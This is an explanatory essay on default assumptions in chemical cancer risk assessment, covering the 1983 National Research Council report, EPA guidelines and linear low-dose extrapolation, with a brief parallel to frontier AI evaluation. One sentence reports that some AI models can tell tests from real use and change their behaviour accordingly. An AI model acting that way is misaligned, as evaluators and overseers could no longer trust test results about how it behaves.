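# Default assumptions in risk assessment, and whether frontier AI needs them

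## What does a risk assessor do when the data run out?

Risk assessment means estimating what harm a hazard may do, to whom, and how probably. In the United States, agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) use it to regulate chemicals that may cause cancer, but the evidence nearly always leaves out the risks they need to estimate. Toxicologists who dose laboratory animals can measure tumour rates only between about 1% and 50%, while regulators want to know about risks near one in a million. The gap can be as large as a factor of ten thousand, according to *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, the second part of *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) by the National Research Council, the body of the US National Academies that wrote the reports discussed here. Assessors have no measurements within that gap, so they have to infer the risk.

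Bigger experiments do not help much. At a risk of one in a million, a laboratory would need a million animals to expect a single extra tumour, and far more to distinguish the effect from chance. According to *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the first chapter of the National Academies' 1983 report, the largest study on record at the time used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%. Mantel and Bryan (1961) had already concluded that nobody could find the dose for a risk of one in 100 million by direct observation. They proposed extending the observed data downward along a deliberately shallow slope, so that the estimated risk would fall only slowly as the dose fell.

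### Four steps, one invented solvent

The 1983 report divides a risk assessment into four steps: hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterization. Each step requires conclusions that go beyond the data, as the example of a hypothetical solvent shows. In a test of the usual design at the time, a laboratory gives 50 rats the highest dose they can tolerate, gives another 50 half as much, and leaves 50 undosed. At the end, 12 rats in the top-dose group, 5 in the half-dose group and none in the undosed group have liver tumours.

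In hazard identification the assessor determines whether the solvent can cause cancer at all. The experiment answers that question for these rats but not for people. Studies of people seldom answer it either, because the risks are low, the disease takes years to appear and everyone is exposed to many substances at once. So the assessor infers from rat to human. Suppose that four of the twelve tumours are benign, and that a parallel test on mice finds nothing. Probably only some benign tumours become malignant, so somebody has to decide whether to count them, and also how far the negative result in mice offsets the tumours in rats. The 1983 committee counted 25 such decision points in this step alone.

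Dose-response assessment relates the size of a dose to the probability of the effect, and it usually requires two extrapolations. The first is from rats to people, who differ in size and metabolic rate. An assessor can match doses by body weight, by surface area or by concentration in air or food, and the choice can change the estimated risk by a factor of up to 35. The second is from high doses to low ones. If people living near the factory take in one hundred-thousandth of the half dose, after conversion from rats, a straight line from the half-dose result (5 rats in 50, or 10%) down to zero gives them a lifetime risk of one in a million. A curve with a threshold, meaning a dose below which the body copes without harm, may give them no risk at all. Both curves can fit the rat data. The high test doses add further uncertainty because they can injure organs and upset hormones, and the National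 Academies noted in 1993 that researchers had linked such effects with both increases and decreases in tumours.

The figure of one hundred-thousandth comes from exposure assessment. Assessors can't monitor the air everywhere people breathe, so they estimate exposure. They put the factory's emission rate into a model of how air carries the vapour, and assume how many hours people spend at home and how many years they stay in the district.

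Risk characterization combines the other three steps into an estimate of the risk to people. According to the 1983 chapter, it requires no additional scientific knowledge, but it still requires judgement. The assessor must decide whether the main figure describes the average resident or a child living at the factory fence, and whether to give a best estimate or an upper limit.

### Default options

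The 1983 committee called the assumptions that assessors use to fill these gaps "inferential bridges". For most gaps, several bridges are scientifically plausible and the data give no reason to choose one over another. A **default option** is the bridge that an agency declares in advance for such cases. The committee defined it as the option that seems best as long as no data contradict it. A **departure** is a decision to set the default aside for a particular chemical, based on specific evidence. For the solvent, the agency's default might be that tumours in rats indicate a hazard to humans. The manufacturer could seek a departure by showing that the tumours arise through a process that doesn't occur in human livers.

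Choosing among plausible assumptions takes scientific knowledge and a value judgement about how to act under uncertainty. The 1983 committee called that judgement "risk assessment policy", and its 1994 successor called it "science policy". Both distinguished it from risk management, in which officials decide what to do about a risk, considering cost, feasibility, law and politics. The choice still involves values when scientists make it. A toxicologist who relies on the most sensitive strain of animal may consider that informed judgement, while a regulator sees a decision about how protective to be. The National Academies chapter describes the result as a mixture of fact, experience and personal values that are hard to separate. Declaring the choice beforehand at least stops an assessor from using one assumption for a chemical the agency wants to regulate and another for a chemical it would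 rather leave alone.

Most of the EPA's defaults are **conservative**, meaning they are more likely to overstate a risk than to understate it. Adam Finkel, a member of the 1994 committee, defended this practice in the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*. An industry coalition had compared the EPA's estimates to inflated forecasts of how long the taxi ride to Dulles Airport takes. Finkel replied that a traveller with a plane to catch wants exactly such a forecast, since arriving ten minutes early is far better for her than arriving ten minutes late. He added that conservatism affects only which error to prefer once society has settled how much money a life is worth. The analogy does not show how early the traveller should leave, and Finkel conceded that reasonable people differ widely on that.

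A risk assessor could also decline to estimate. Another National Academies committee took that view of the EPA's cancer figures. It held that scientific knowledge did not permit "meaningful and safe quantification" of human risk from animal tests, and that the agency should abandon or greatly modify its practice. The committee's description of the evidence is hard to fault, but its advice leaves the regulator in an awkward position, because the factory keeps emitting solvent in the meantime. Finkel replied that in managing risks, to reserve judgement is to judge the status quo acceptable. History gives him some support. Before agencies took up low-dose estimates in the 1970s, they banned carcinogens where they could, set some limits by what was technically feasible and, according to the National Research Council, in many cases simply ignored carcinogenic pollutants.

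### Unknown values and unknown theories

Assessors distinguish **parameter uncertainty**, doubt about the value of some quantity in a model, from **model uncertainty**, doubt about which theory is correct. Uncertainty about how much solvent leaves the chimney is the first kind, and uncertainty about whether the solvent has a threshold is the second. The answer to the threshold question can change the estimated risk by a factor of 1,000 or more, even with the same data.

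The National Research Council used two hypothetical tests to show why the difference matters. In one, 3 of 30 mice develop tumours. The best estimate of the risk to mice is 10%, but because the test is so small, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 20%. In the other, 200 of 1,000 mice develop tumours, so the risk to mice is 20% with hardly any sampling error, but scientists give even odds that the result is relevant to humans. The human risk is therefore either 20% or zero, and the average is again 10%.

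A risk assessor should treat the two averages differently. In the small test, 10% is a fair guess at a real quantity, and testing more mice would make it more precise. But both camps of scientists reject 10% as the answer in the large test, and testing more mice would not change that. The Council compared the second case to a hurricane that one model predicts will hit New Orleans and another predicts will hit Tampa. If a relief agency sends its crews to Alabama, halfway between, they will be in the wrong place whichever model is right.

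Defaults exist mainly for this second problem. An agency can often replace an assumed value with a measurement, such as by testing a chimney instead of using the standard emission factor for that type of plant, but it cannot run an experiment that would reveal the shape of the curve at one in a million. So wherever theories compete, the agency names one as the default, and the assessor reports how uncertain the parameters are, assuming that theory is right. The Council still wanted decision-makers to hear about plausible rivals separately, rather than have them blended into one figure. It also accepted that blending can be useful. An agency dividing a research budget among many chemicals does better with a probability attached to each model, and over a long run of similar decisions, blending the models might even be the best strategy.

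### The linear default, taken apart

In its 1986 guidelines, the EPA told assessors to extrapolate from high doses to low ones using the "linearized multistage procedure" unless they had adequate information to the contrary. At low doses, this procedure makes the estimated risk proportional to the dose, so a thousandfold lower dose gives a thousandfold lower risk, and the risk is zero only when the dose is zero. In 1994, the National Academies committee found three separate propositions in that instruction, two scientific and one about policy.

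One scientific proposition is that the linear model has substantial support in data and biological theory, and that for most carcinogens no alternative has enough support to replace it. Part of the theoretical support is a mathematical argument by Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976). Some cancers arise without the chemical. If the chemical adds to a process already under way, a small dose moves a person a short distance along a dose-response curve that is already rising, and a short piece of a smooth curve is close to straight. If *P* is the probability of cancer, *b* is the background process expressed as a dose, and *d* is the added dose, then the extra risk, *P*(*b* + *d*) − *P*(*b*), is roughly *d* times the slope of the curve at *b*. They showed that the response is linear at low doses under almost any model, provided that the chemical does add to the background process.

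That proviso matters because the argument does not cover a chemical that causes tumours only after overwhelming some bodily defence, by a route that plays no part in ordinary cancers. Such cases are hard to settle by observation. In the 24,000-animal study, bladder tumours seemed to appear only above a certain dose, but replotting the data at finer resolution showed that they increased with dose from the lowest level tested. Even where each person has a threshold, thresholds differ between people, so a single threshold probably would not hold for a whole population.

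The other scientific proposition is that the linear model is more conservative than most of its plausible rivals. Analysts can check this by fitting several models to the same experiment. For dimethylnitrosamine, a carcinogen, three models put the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million at 0.03, 0.04 (the multistage model) and 2.7 parts per billion. A smaller dose for the same risk means a more potent chemical, so the model that gave 0.03 is the most conservative, and its estimate is ninety times lower than the least conservative one. The proposition is limited to plausible rivals because a curve that rises more steeply than a straight line at low doses would be more conservative still. The 1983 committee thought most specialists would disregard such a curve, since it is very hard to conceive of a biological mechanism that would produce one.

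The policy judgement is that an agency should choose a conservative model when models compete, and toxicological studies cannot confirm or refute it. A company that produces evidence of a threshold for its solvent is disputing the science as applied to one chemical, while a critic who wants every estimate to be the most likely one is disputing the policy. The 1994 committee was divided over whether to aim for conservative estimates or the most likely ones, and left that choice to the policy process.

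The straight line is therefore a default assumption, not a finding about the solvent, and the EPA acknowledged that the true relation might be curved. The agency may depart from the default, but the burden of persuasion falls on whoever argues that it should. If the solvent's maker offers no adequate evidence of a threshold, the estimate stays at one in a million.

In the early 1950s O. G. Fitzhugh and A. Lehman, two scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, proposed a safety factor of 100 for food additives and pesticide residues. The limit would be the dose at which animals showed no effect, divided by 100. They allowed a factor of ten because people may be more sensitive than laboratory animals, and another ten because some people are more sensitive than the average. They did not try to calculate the probability of harm. Unlike the linear default, which is part of the calculation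 and changes the estimated risk if replaced, a safety factor is applied afterwards to leave a margin between a dose already identified and the dose that people may receive. This distinction is less clear in practice, because each factor of ten also rests on an inference about species or about people. Barnes and Dourson (1988) describe how an EPA work group adopted the name "uncertainty factor", which it considered less value-laden, partly to distinguish assessment from management.

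Assessors of advanced AI models face the same problem, because they can only partly test a model's dangerous abilities and must infer the rest. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised in *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, warns that current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Even after a clean result, the assessor must therefore make some assumption about how the model would behave outside the test.

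## What did the 1983 report separate, and why?

In the 1983 report, which specialists often call the Red Book (National Research Council, 1994), the committee accepted that risk assessments contain policy judgements. It asked agencies to keep those judgements separate from the decision on whether to regulate a particular chemical. This was narrower than the separation of science from policy that many summaries credit to the report. The committee also advised against moving the assessors into a separate organisation.

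### The request from Congress

Before the 1970s, federal regulation of toxic chemicals dealt mainly with poisoning, and officials set limits using safety factors. Safety factors were little help with cancer, because nobody could demonstrate a harmless dose above zero. According to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), better tests then identified more suspect chemicals, and better instruments detected them at ever lower concentrations. Animal experiments had reportedly linked some 1,500 substances to cancer, though some experiments were of doubtful design. Scientists had firmly linked fewer than 30 to cancer in people, and they had tested only about 7,000 of more than five million known chemicals.

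Agencies had to act on this evidence in the face of opposition. A manufacturer could estimate what a ban would cost, but nobody could identify the people it would save. Critics attacked decisions on saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde insulation and asbestos, and Congress passed a special law to keep saccharin on the market. Some feared that agencies would distort the science to fit their policies. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, proposed having a central science panel outside the agencies do the assessments, and a bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 638, had a similar aim.

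Congress ordered a study, and the Food and Drug Administration paid the National Academy of Sciences to do it. A committee of fourteen worked from October 1981 to January 1983 under Reuel Stallones of the University of Texas School of Public Health. Its members included a health and safety specialist from the United Auto Workers, an employee of the chemical company American Cyanamid, and Kenny Crump, who helped make the argument for low-dose linearity.

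The National Academies' *Summary* lists the three questions Congress wanted answered: whether agencies should separate risk assessment from policymaking, whether a single organisation could do the assessments for all of them, and whether they could all follow the same guidelines. The committee wanted assessment and policy kept distinct without a reorganisation, rejected a single outside assessor, and supported common guidelines.

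### A distinction without a new organisation

The National Academies' *Recommendations*, the report's final chapter, says the committee's survey of agencies found no clear evidence that moving assessors away from policy staff kept policy out of their work. The survey was a weak test because the agencies differed in many other ways and, according to the National Academies' *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, most had made little effort to keep the two groups sharply apart. The clearest exception was workplace safety. According to the National Academies, in 1970 Congress put the health experts on whom the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was to rely in a different department, where it believed they would be less exposed to political influence.

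The committee had a better argument against separation, which was that assessors and officials need information from each other. An assessor cannot estimate how much a new filter on the solvent factory's chimney would reduce the risk unless she knows that officials are considering one. Officials need to ask her how good the evidence is and how much her estimate depends on her assumptions. An outside body might also deliver its assessments late or in a form that officials could not use. Any organisation that both assesses risks and decides what to do about them faces this trade-off, including AI developers. The committee also thought the basic problem was a shortage of data, which reorganisation would not fix.

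It recommended instead that agencies maintain a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and choosing what to do about them. Assessment includes the scientific findings and the policy judgements needed to turn them into an estimate, so it covers whether to count the solvent's benign tumours, which is partly a policy question. The number of jobs the factory supports is a matter for risk management and must not affect that decision. The committee warned that if such concerns even appeared to influence an assessment, the assessment could lose its credibility and the regulation could lose its legitimacy.

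The committee proposed several procedures to maintain the distinction. Before deciding whether to regulate, an agency would write a full assessment and make it public. In it, the assessors would state their assumptions, acknowledge gaps in the data and justify any departure from the guidelines. The committee wanted the same for important decisions not to regulate, such as refusing a petition about a chemical to which many people are exposed. Independent scientists would review the assessment before the agency announced a proposal, because agencies seemed less receptive to criticism afterwards. The agency would have to discuss the reviewers' important criticisms publicly but would not be bound by their verdict.

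The committee also wanted all agencies to follow the same **inference guidelines**, meaning written choices among possible inferences, made once and then applied to every chemical. It made an exception for exposure assessment, because air, water and food need different models. A permanent Board on Risk Assessment Methods, preferably under the National Academies, would draft the guidelines. Its members would be volunteer experts who met for a day or two each month and never assessed a particular chemical. Where scientists agreed on an inference, the Board would recommend it. Where they disagreed, the Board would rule out the options that science could not support and comment on the rest, and officials would choose a default after hearing from the public. Committee members disagreed about whether the Board should also say which remaining option it preferred. Some saw no harm in that if the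 Board labelled the preference as its members' judgement, while others thought scientists would then be recommending policy and implying a certainty that nobody had.

The Board's prospects were uncertain from the start. In the report's cover letter, Frank Press, chairman of the National Research Council, wrote that the proposal came from the committee alone and that the Academy would consider any request for such a board "de novo" (afresh). It is unclear whether anyone ever made such a request. In 1986 the EPA set out its defaults in its own cancer guidelines, not in guidelines drafted by a board for the whole government.

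### How rigid should a guideline be?

In the National Academies' *Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment*, the committee compared the cancer guidelines that agencies had been writing for a decade. In the early 1970s, the EPA's lawyers had summarised their experts' testimony against several pesticides as a set of cancer principles, which implied that only a total ban would do. Scientists, companies and members of Congress objected, so in 1976 the agency published a text that told staff first to determine whether a substance posed a cancer risk, and then to use numerical estimates to help decide what to do about it. Most interested parties accepted the text, perhaps because it required so little. It filled less than a page of the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and left most inferences to the assessor. The committee thought such broad principles could allow too much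 discretion in particular cases.

OSHA went to the other extreme. It had completed only seven rulemakings in nine years, and it partly blamed the need to argue the same scientific questions again for every chemical. In 1980 it settled those questions in a binding regulation, which took three years, 45 of its own witnesses and a record of more than 250,000 pages. The rules were strict. For example, a company could argue that its chemical caused only benign tumours only if it had at least two well-conducted tests in each of two mammal species. Each test had to cover the animals' full lifetimes, and a qualified pathologist had to have examined every slide. The company also had to show that every tumour was of a type known not to turn malignant, or was still benign when observed.

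The rule was meant to save time, yet by 1983 OSHA had published no assessments based on it, and new leaders were reconsidering the whole policy. Industry complained that the rule would keep OSHA from taking account of new science. OSHA had provided for reviews every three years and for petitions from the public, but any amendment required a separate formal rulemaking.

Guidelines could be as detailed as OSHA's rule without being as rigid. In 1979 four agencies, including OSHA and the EPA, published joint guidelines as the Interagency Regulatory Liaison Group. Like OSHA's rule, these covered more than 20 inferences about whether a substance is a hazard. They also counted benign tumours as evidence of cancer, "unless definitive evidence is provided" that the chemical could not cause malignant ones, but they did not prescribe what that evidence must be. To help inexperienced assessors, they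 listed tumour types that look benign in test animals but are known to become malignant. Assessors therefore had detailed guidance but could still treat unusual cases differently.

The group's approach was flexible partly because it told assessors to consider several factors for converting animal doses to human ones, without choosing a default. Without a default, an assessor can still pick the factor that gives the preferred answer. The joint guidelines had no legal status, and industry criticised the agencies for adopting them before analysing the public's comments. The Reagan administration disbanded the group in 1981.

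The Consumer Product Safety Commission published guidelines in 1978 but never used them. They had no regulatory status, but the Commission had said it would adhere to them. A court ruled that it had issued them illegally because it had not let the public comment. Apparently, an agency had to allow public comment on its assumptions even if it did not call them regulations.

The committee looked for a legal form between OSHA's regulation and a recommendation. A regulation on benign tumours would stop both the agency and a company from disputing the issue in later cases, while a recommendation would leave the agency free to ignore its own advice. The committee proposed that agencies adopt guidelines as "established procedures". An agency would have to follow its guideline until it formally changed it, but a company could still argue that the guideline was wrong in general or wrong for its chemical.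 The wording matters as much as the legal form, because even a regulation can allow exceptions by stating that assessors should "ordinarily" combine benign and malignant tumours.

Default options made the guidelines flexible, and reviewers would check the reasons for any departure from them. The committee asked that the guidelines include criteria for exceptions if possible but proposed none itself, and those criteria became the central dispute in 1994.

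### Choosing before the case arrives

An assessor can count all 12 tumours in the top-dose group if her agency wants to restrict the solvent, or leave out the four benign ones and count eight if it doesn't. Scientists could defend either figure, so a reviewer would struggle to show that she had chosen it to suit the decision. But if the agency decided years earlier whether to count benign tumours for all chemicals, she has no choice to make. Honest agencies benefit too, because they can answer an accusation of bias by showing that they treat every chemical the same way. The National Academies added that arguments about assumptions would move from individual chemicals, where money is at stake, to a general discussion of the science.

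Written guidelines still allow new officials to change the defaults for every chemical at once, though they force the officials to do so openly. The 1983 committee recognised that an agency's general outlook could shape all its assessments. In the law review article *Good Science, Bad Regulation, and Toxic Risk Assessment* (1988), Howard Latin pointed out that agencies under different administrations had adopted conflicting principles, which suggested to him that regulators often choose their assumptions with policy in mind.

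Exceptions could also let bias back in, since an agency could find that every chemical it favours is a special case. The committee relied on its review panels to prevent this. It also conceded that no general rule can settle some judgements, such as how good a particular study is. Its review showed that existing guidelines had not always constrained assessors, because assessments were so vague about their assumptions that outsiders often could not tell whether the assessors had followed the guidelines. Guidelines are therefore of little use without written assessments that state their assumptions clearly. The committee had no working example of the whole arrangement, so it based its case on reasoning and on the failures of other designs.

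### Can values stay out of the estimate?

Industry objected that agencies were letting values into risk assessment. The American Industrial Health Council wanted scientists to give their best estimate of the real risk and leave caution to the regulators, who could then weigh it against cost. The committee replied that risk assessment must always include policy, and that the important questions are which policy it contains and whether assessors apply it consistently. The committee also considered guidelines that would list every plausible inference without designating a preferred one. With perhaps 40 decision points, the resulting range of estimates could be too wide to use. Even two options at each point would give about a trillion combinations. Regulators would then choose among the estimates case by case, with the same opportunities for bias that guidelines were supposed to remove.

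Philosophers call the general version of this point the argument from **inductive risk**. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), observed that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Counting benign tumours as evidence of cancer makes the agency less likely to miss a carcinogen and more likely to restrict a harmless chemical. Toxicologists can say how often such tumours become malignant, but not which mistake is worse.

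*Assuming the Conclusions*, a study of cancer policy from 1976 to 1984, followed ten disputed inferences through nine policy documents and concluded that a mixture of facts and values was inevitable. Latin went further and argued that social policy should have as prominent a part in choosing a risk estimate as in deciding which risks to accept. He noted that rival estimates of the risk from saccharin had differed by a factor of more than a million. When estimates differ that much, whoever picks one may have settled whether the risk is acceptable before the official responsible for that decision sees the estimate.

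Other critics doubted that agencies could draw the line honestly. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a book about scientific advisers to US regulators, Sheila Jasanoff argued that experts and officials negotiate the boundary between science and policy as they go along. Wendy Wagner argued in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995) that agencies present policy choices as scientific findings to protect themselves from political and legal challenge.

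Much of this criticism is consistent with the 1983 committee's view. The committee said that nobody could remove policy from risk assessment, and it asked agencies to state their policy judgements so that others could dispute them. Rudner's argument shows that somebody must weigh the two mistakes, but not that the assessor should do so afresh for each chemical, or with the factory's payroll in mind. Wagner's diagnosis strengthens the case for declaring defaults, since an agency that has published its assumption as a policy choice will find it harder to pass it off later as a scientific finding.

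The reply is weaker in two places. First, the committee claimed only that agencies could identify most of the places where policy entered an assessment, and a scientist cannot declare a value judgement she does not notice. Second, Latin also objected to uniformity. The committee thought that two agencies could share one estimate and then apply their different laws to it. Latin thought that an agency choosing among uncertain estimates should also consider whether its law puts safety first, the cost of studying each chemical separately, and the chance that a wrong estimate would lead to catastrophe. The committee's arrangement can work if officials know how far the estimate depends on the defaults. An official who receives a single figure, without being told that another assumption would have made it a thousand times smaller, cannot correct for the caution already in it.

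Latin directed much of his criticism at the EPA's 1986 guidelines, in which the agency told assessors to use the "most scientifically appropriate interpretation" and to work independently of the consequences of regulation. The 1983 committee had also wanted to keep the consequences of regulating a particular chemical out of the assessment. But the EPA's wording could suggest that assessors can choose an interpretation on scientific grounds alone, which the committee had denied.

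### The revisions of 1996 and 2009

Later National Research Council committees kept the distinction but changed who takes part in an assessment, and when. *Understanding Risk* (1996) objected that a technically sound assessment may not answer the questions people have. People living near the solvent factory might worry more about miscarriages than about liver cancer, and an assessment confined to tumours would not help them. The 1996 committee wanted officials and affected people to help frame the problem at the start and to stay involved throughout the analysis. It called this an "analytic-deliberative" process, in which discussion guides the analysis and the results inform further discussion. This brings in values that assessors might overlook, but it also gives interested parties more chances to press for convenient assumptions.

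*Science and Decisions* (2009), by a third committee, put much of that discussion into a planning phase. Officials, assessors and affected people would first agree on the problem and the options for dealing with it. Assessors would then carry out the four steps from the 1983 report with those options in mind, and officials would decide afterwards. The 2009 committee still insisted that officials' preferences among the options must not improperly influence the estimates.

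## Which defaults did regulators declare, and how do they set the number?

The EPA responded quickly to the 1983 committee's call for inference guidelines. Staff scientists began drafting in January 1984, and after two years of review the agency published its defaults in *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (1986). It did not issue final replacements until 2005. According to *Risk Methods*, a guide from the non-profit toxicology group TERA, assessors used the 1986 guidelines for almost all the cancer assessments in IRIS, the agency's database of chemical hazards.

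Companies, trade associations and others sent 62 sets of comments on the draft. Many objected that it did not clearly separate scientific facts from policy choices, and the agency's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists, made a similar criticism. The EPA responded by marking some of its policy choices with phrases such as "the Agency takes the position that". It marked its rule for converting doses between species this way, but not the linear model, which usually affects the estimate far more. It also never set out the policy reasons for its defaults, so in 1994 the National Academies committee had to compile its own list of the important ones.

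### Is the chemical a hazard to people?

Because human studies seldom settle whether a chemical causes cancer in people, the EPA treated a chemical with sufficient evidence of cancer in animals as if it posed a cancer risk to people. Its *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) justifies this on the biological grounds that species share the basic mechanisms that control cell growth, and that chemicals that cause cancer in both animals and people usually do so in at least one of the same organs. The second reason is weaker than it looks because it covers only chemicals that cause cancer in both, so it doesn't show how many animal carcinogens don't cause cancer in people.

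This default overstates the risk when a tumour depends on something specific to the test animal. A companion default can understate it. If well-conducted tests in two species find no cancer and nothing else suggests a danger, assessors conclude that the chemical is probably not a human carcinogen. That reasoning would fail for arsenic, which clearly causes cancer in people but has little or no effect in animals. Standard tests can also miss small increases in tumours.

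Under the 1986 defaults, the hypothetical solvent's rat tumours count despite the negative test in mice, because a positive result in one species, strain or sex generally stands despite negative results in others. The assessor also counts the four benign tumours, unless pathologists think that tumours of that type cannot turn malignant. The EPA reasoned that chemicals that cause benign tumours often cause malignant ones too, and that benign tumours often become malignant. Including the four raises the tumour rate in the top-dose group from 16% to 24%. That overstates the risk if some of them would have stayed benign, but the EPA required assessors to show how much the benign tumours contributed, so a sceptical reader can subtract them.

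Mouse liver tumours caused more argument. Some strains of mice often develop them without exposure to any chemical, and many commenters thought the EPA gave them too much weight. The agency kept its position that such tumours alone could be sufficient evidence if the tests met its other criteria, such as replication. But it listed findings that might lead an assessor to downgrade the evidence to "limited", such as tumours in only one sex or only at the highest dose. It gave no such list for most of its other defaults.

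Assessors summed up the evidence with a letter, from A for known human carcinogens to E for chemicals with good evidence that they do not cause cancer. The solvent would probably fall into Group C, "possible human carcinogen", because the evidence on it comes from a single experiment. The letter did not change the calculation, and the EPA generally wanted numerical estimates for Group C chemicals too, with the letter printed beside the number.

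### Which animals, and what dose?

When several animal tests exist, the assessor has to choose which to base the estimate on. The EPA preferred adequate human data, then data from the species that responds most like people. Usually nobody knows which species that is, so by default the EPA gave the most weight to the acceptable data set showing the greatest sensitivity. It reasoned that people might be as sensitive as the most sensitive animal, though it had no evidence that they generally are.

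The resulting estimate is too high if people resemble the more resistant species. Gold, Gaylor and Slone (2003) note in *Comparison of cancer risk estimates based on a variety of risk assessment* that repeated tests of the same chemical give potencies that vary by a factor of four around the median. Picking the highest of several results therefore tends to select one that is high by chance, which can raise the estimate further. The estimate may still be too low for some people, because people differ in genes, diet and health far more than laboratory rats of one strain do.

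Another default converts a rat's dose into a human one. In 1986 the EPA scaled doses by body surface area, because certain effects of drugs vary between species roughly in proportion to it. Surface area is roughly proportional to body weight to the power 2/3, so under this default the dose per kilogram that carries a given risk falls with weight to the power 1/3. A 70 kg person weighs 200 times as much as a 0.35 kg rat, and the cube root of 200 is about 5.8. A dose of 10 mg per kilogram in the rat therefore corresponds to about 1.7 mg per kilogram in the person.

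Several commenters argued that matching by body weight was equally appropriate. That would leave the dose at 10 mg per kilogram and make the chemical look 5.8 times less potent. The EPA later chose a method between the two, scaling by body weight to the power 3/4. This divides the dose per kilogram by the fourth root of 200, or about 3.8, so the rat's 10 mg becomes 2.7 mg. The choice of power matters more for smaller animals. For a 30-gram mouse, the factors of 5.8 and 3.8 become about 13 and 7. The EPA described the 3/4 power as an unbiased estimate rather than a conservative one.

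People's exposure also varies over time, while laboratories usually dose rats steadily for life. The EPA's default was to average a person's total dose over every day of their life. Someone who lives near the solvent factory for seven years out of seventy would then have a tenth of the risk of a lifelong resident. The agency acknowledged in 2005 that this averaging could understate the risk by a factor of two to five in some circumstances and overstate it in others, depending partly on the person's age at exposure.

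### Why the curve becomes a straight line

The idea that no dose of a carcinogen is safe came from research on radiation. Hermann Muller showed in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, and later experiments suggested that mutations increase in proportion to the dose. In 1956 a National Academy of Sciences committee advised assuming that even small doses of radiation can cause genetic harm. By the 1970s, regulators were applying similar reasoning to chemicals. The analogy is closest for chemicals that alter DNA directly, since a single reaction could in theory start a cancer.

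The EPA's default model rested on a theory by Armitage and Doll, in which a line of cells passes through several stages on its way to cancer. The theory fits the way many cancers become more common with age. As the *Lay Description of the Linearized Multistage Model* explains, Crump and Howe then added the chemical, assuming that it speeds up each stage in proportion to the dose *d*. Suppose there are two stages, with background rates *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the chemical adds *b*₁*d* to one and *b*₂*d* to the other. Cells have to pass both stages, so the rates multiply:

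(*a*₁ + *b*₁*d*)(*a*₂ + *b*₂*d*) = *a*₁*a*₂ + (*a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁)*d* + *b*₁*b*₂*d*²

With more stages, the expression contains higher powers of *d*. The lifetime probability of cancer then takes the general form:

*P*(*d*) = 1 − exp[−(*q*₀ + *q*₁*d* + *q*₂*d*² + …)]

The assessor estimates the *q*s by fitting the formula to the tumour counts, with none allowed to be negative. *q*₀ represents cancers that occur without the chemical. The linear coefficient *q*₁ corresponds to the bracket *a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁ in the two-stage case. It is above zero if the chemical speeds up either stage and the other stage proceeds at some rate without the chemical.

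Regulators want to know the extra risk, meaning the chance that the chemical causes a tumour in someone who would not otherwise have had one. That is [*P*(*d*) − *P*(0)] / [1 − *P*(0)], which simplifies to 1 − exp[−(*q*₁*d* + *q*₂*d*² + …)]. When the sum *q*₁*d* + *q*₂*d*² + … is small, the extra risk is almost equal to it. If *q*₁*d* and *q*₂*d*² are equal at the test dose, then at a dose 10,000 times lower, *q*₁*d* is 10,000 times smaller and *q*₂*d*² is 100 million times smaller. Almost all the remaining risk comes from *q*₁*d*, which rises in a straight line with dose.

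For the solvent, if the half dose is one unit, the curve that best fits 0, 5 and 12 tumours in groups of 50 has *q*₁ = 0.074 and *q*₂ = 0.032. People near the factory take in one hundred-thousandth of a unit, so their extra risk is about 0.7 in a million. The groups are small, so the true curve could be steeper. With *q*₁ = 0.18 and no squared term, the formula predicts about eight tumours in the half-dose group and fifteen in the top group. This is about the largest *q*₁ statistically compatible with the counts at the 95% level. Assessors call this upper confidence limit *q*₁\* and report it as the chemical's potency. It gives the residents an extra risk of 1.8 in a million. The EPA would have rounded this to 2 in a million, because it thought such estimates too imprecise for more than one significant figure.

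Using the upper limit is cautious, and it also makes the estimate more stable. If the half-dose group had developed three tumours instead of five, the best-fitting *q*₁ would be zero. Only the squared term would remain, and the best estimate of the residents' risk would drop by a factor of about 100,000, from 0.7 in a million to less than one in 100 billion. The upper limit would fall only from 0.18 to 0.14, because an assessor can't exclude a modest linear term with 50 animals in a group. Some curve with a positive *q*₁ is always compatible with the counts, so the upper limit is always a straight line at low doses.

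The 95% figure accounts only for random variation among the rats. The *Lay Description of the Linearized Multistage Model* points out that a good fit at high doses can't show whether the model is right at low ones. The EPA called the result a plausible upper limit, told assessors to state that the true risk "may be as low as zero", and admitted that it had no established way to make a best estimate. It also recognised that the formula would not fit some results, such as tumour counts that level off at high doses, and said that assessors might then need to make adjustments "to achieve low-dose linearity". That wording suggests that the agency mainly wanted a straight line at low doses and used the multistage theory to justify it.

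### A line from the point of departure

In 2005 the EPA adopted a simpler method. The assessor fits a curve only within the range of the laboratory results and uses it to find the dose that causes a small but measurable effect, often 10%. That dose, or its lower confidence limit, is the **point of departure**. If the evidence does not show how the chemical causes cancer, the assessor draws a straight line from that point to zero. This time the EPA openly gave a policy reason, which was that people generally consider linear extrapolation protective of health.

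Suppose the point of departure, already converted to human terms, is a 10% effect at 10 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. The slope of the line is 0.1 divided by 10, or 0.01 for each milligram per kilogram a day. The risk at any lower dose is the slope multiplied by the dose, so the dose for a one-in-a-million risk is 0.000001 divided by 0.01, or 0.0001 mg per kilogram a day.

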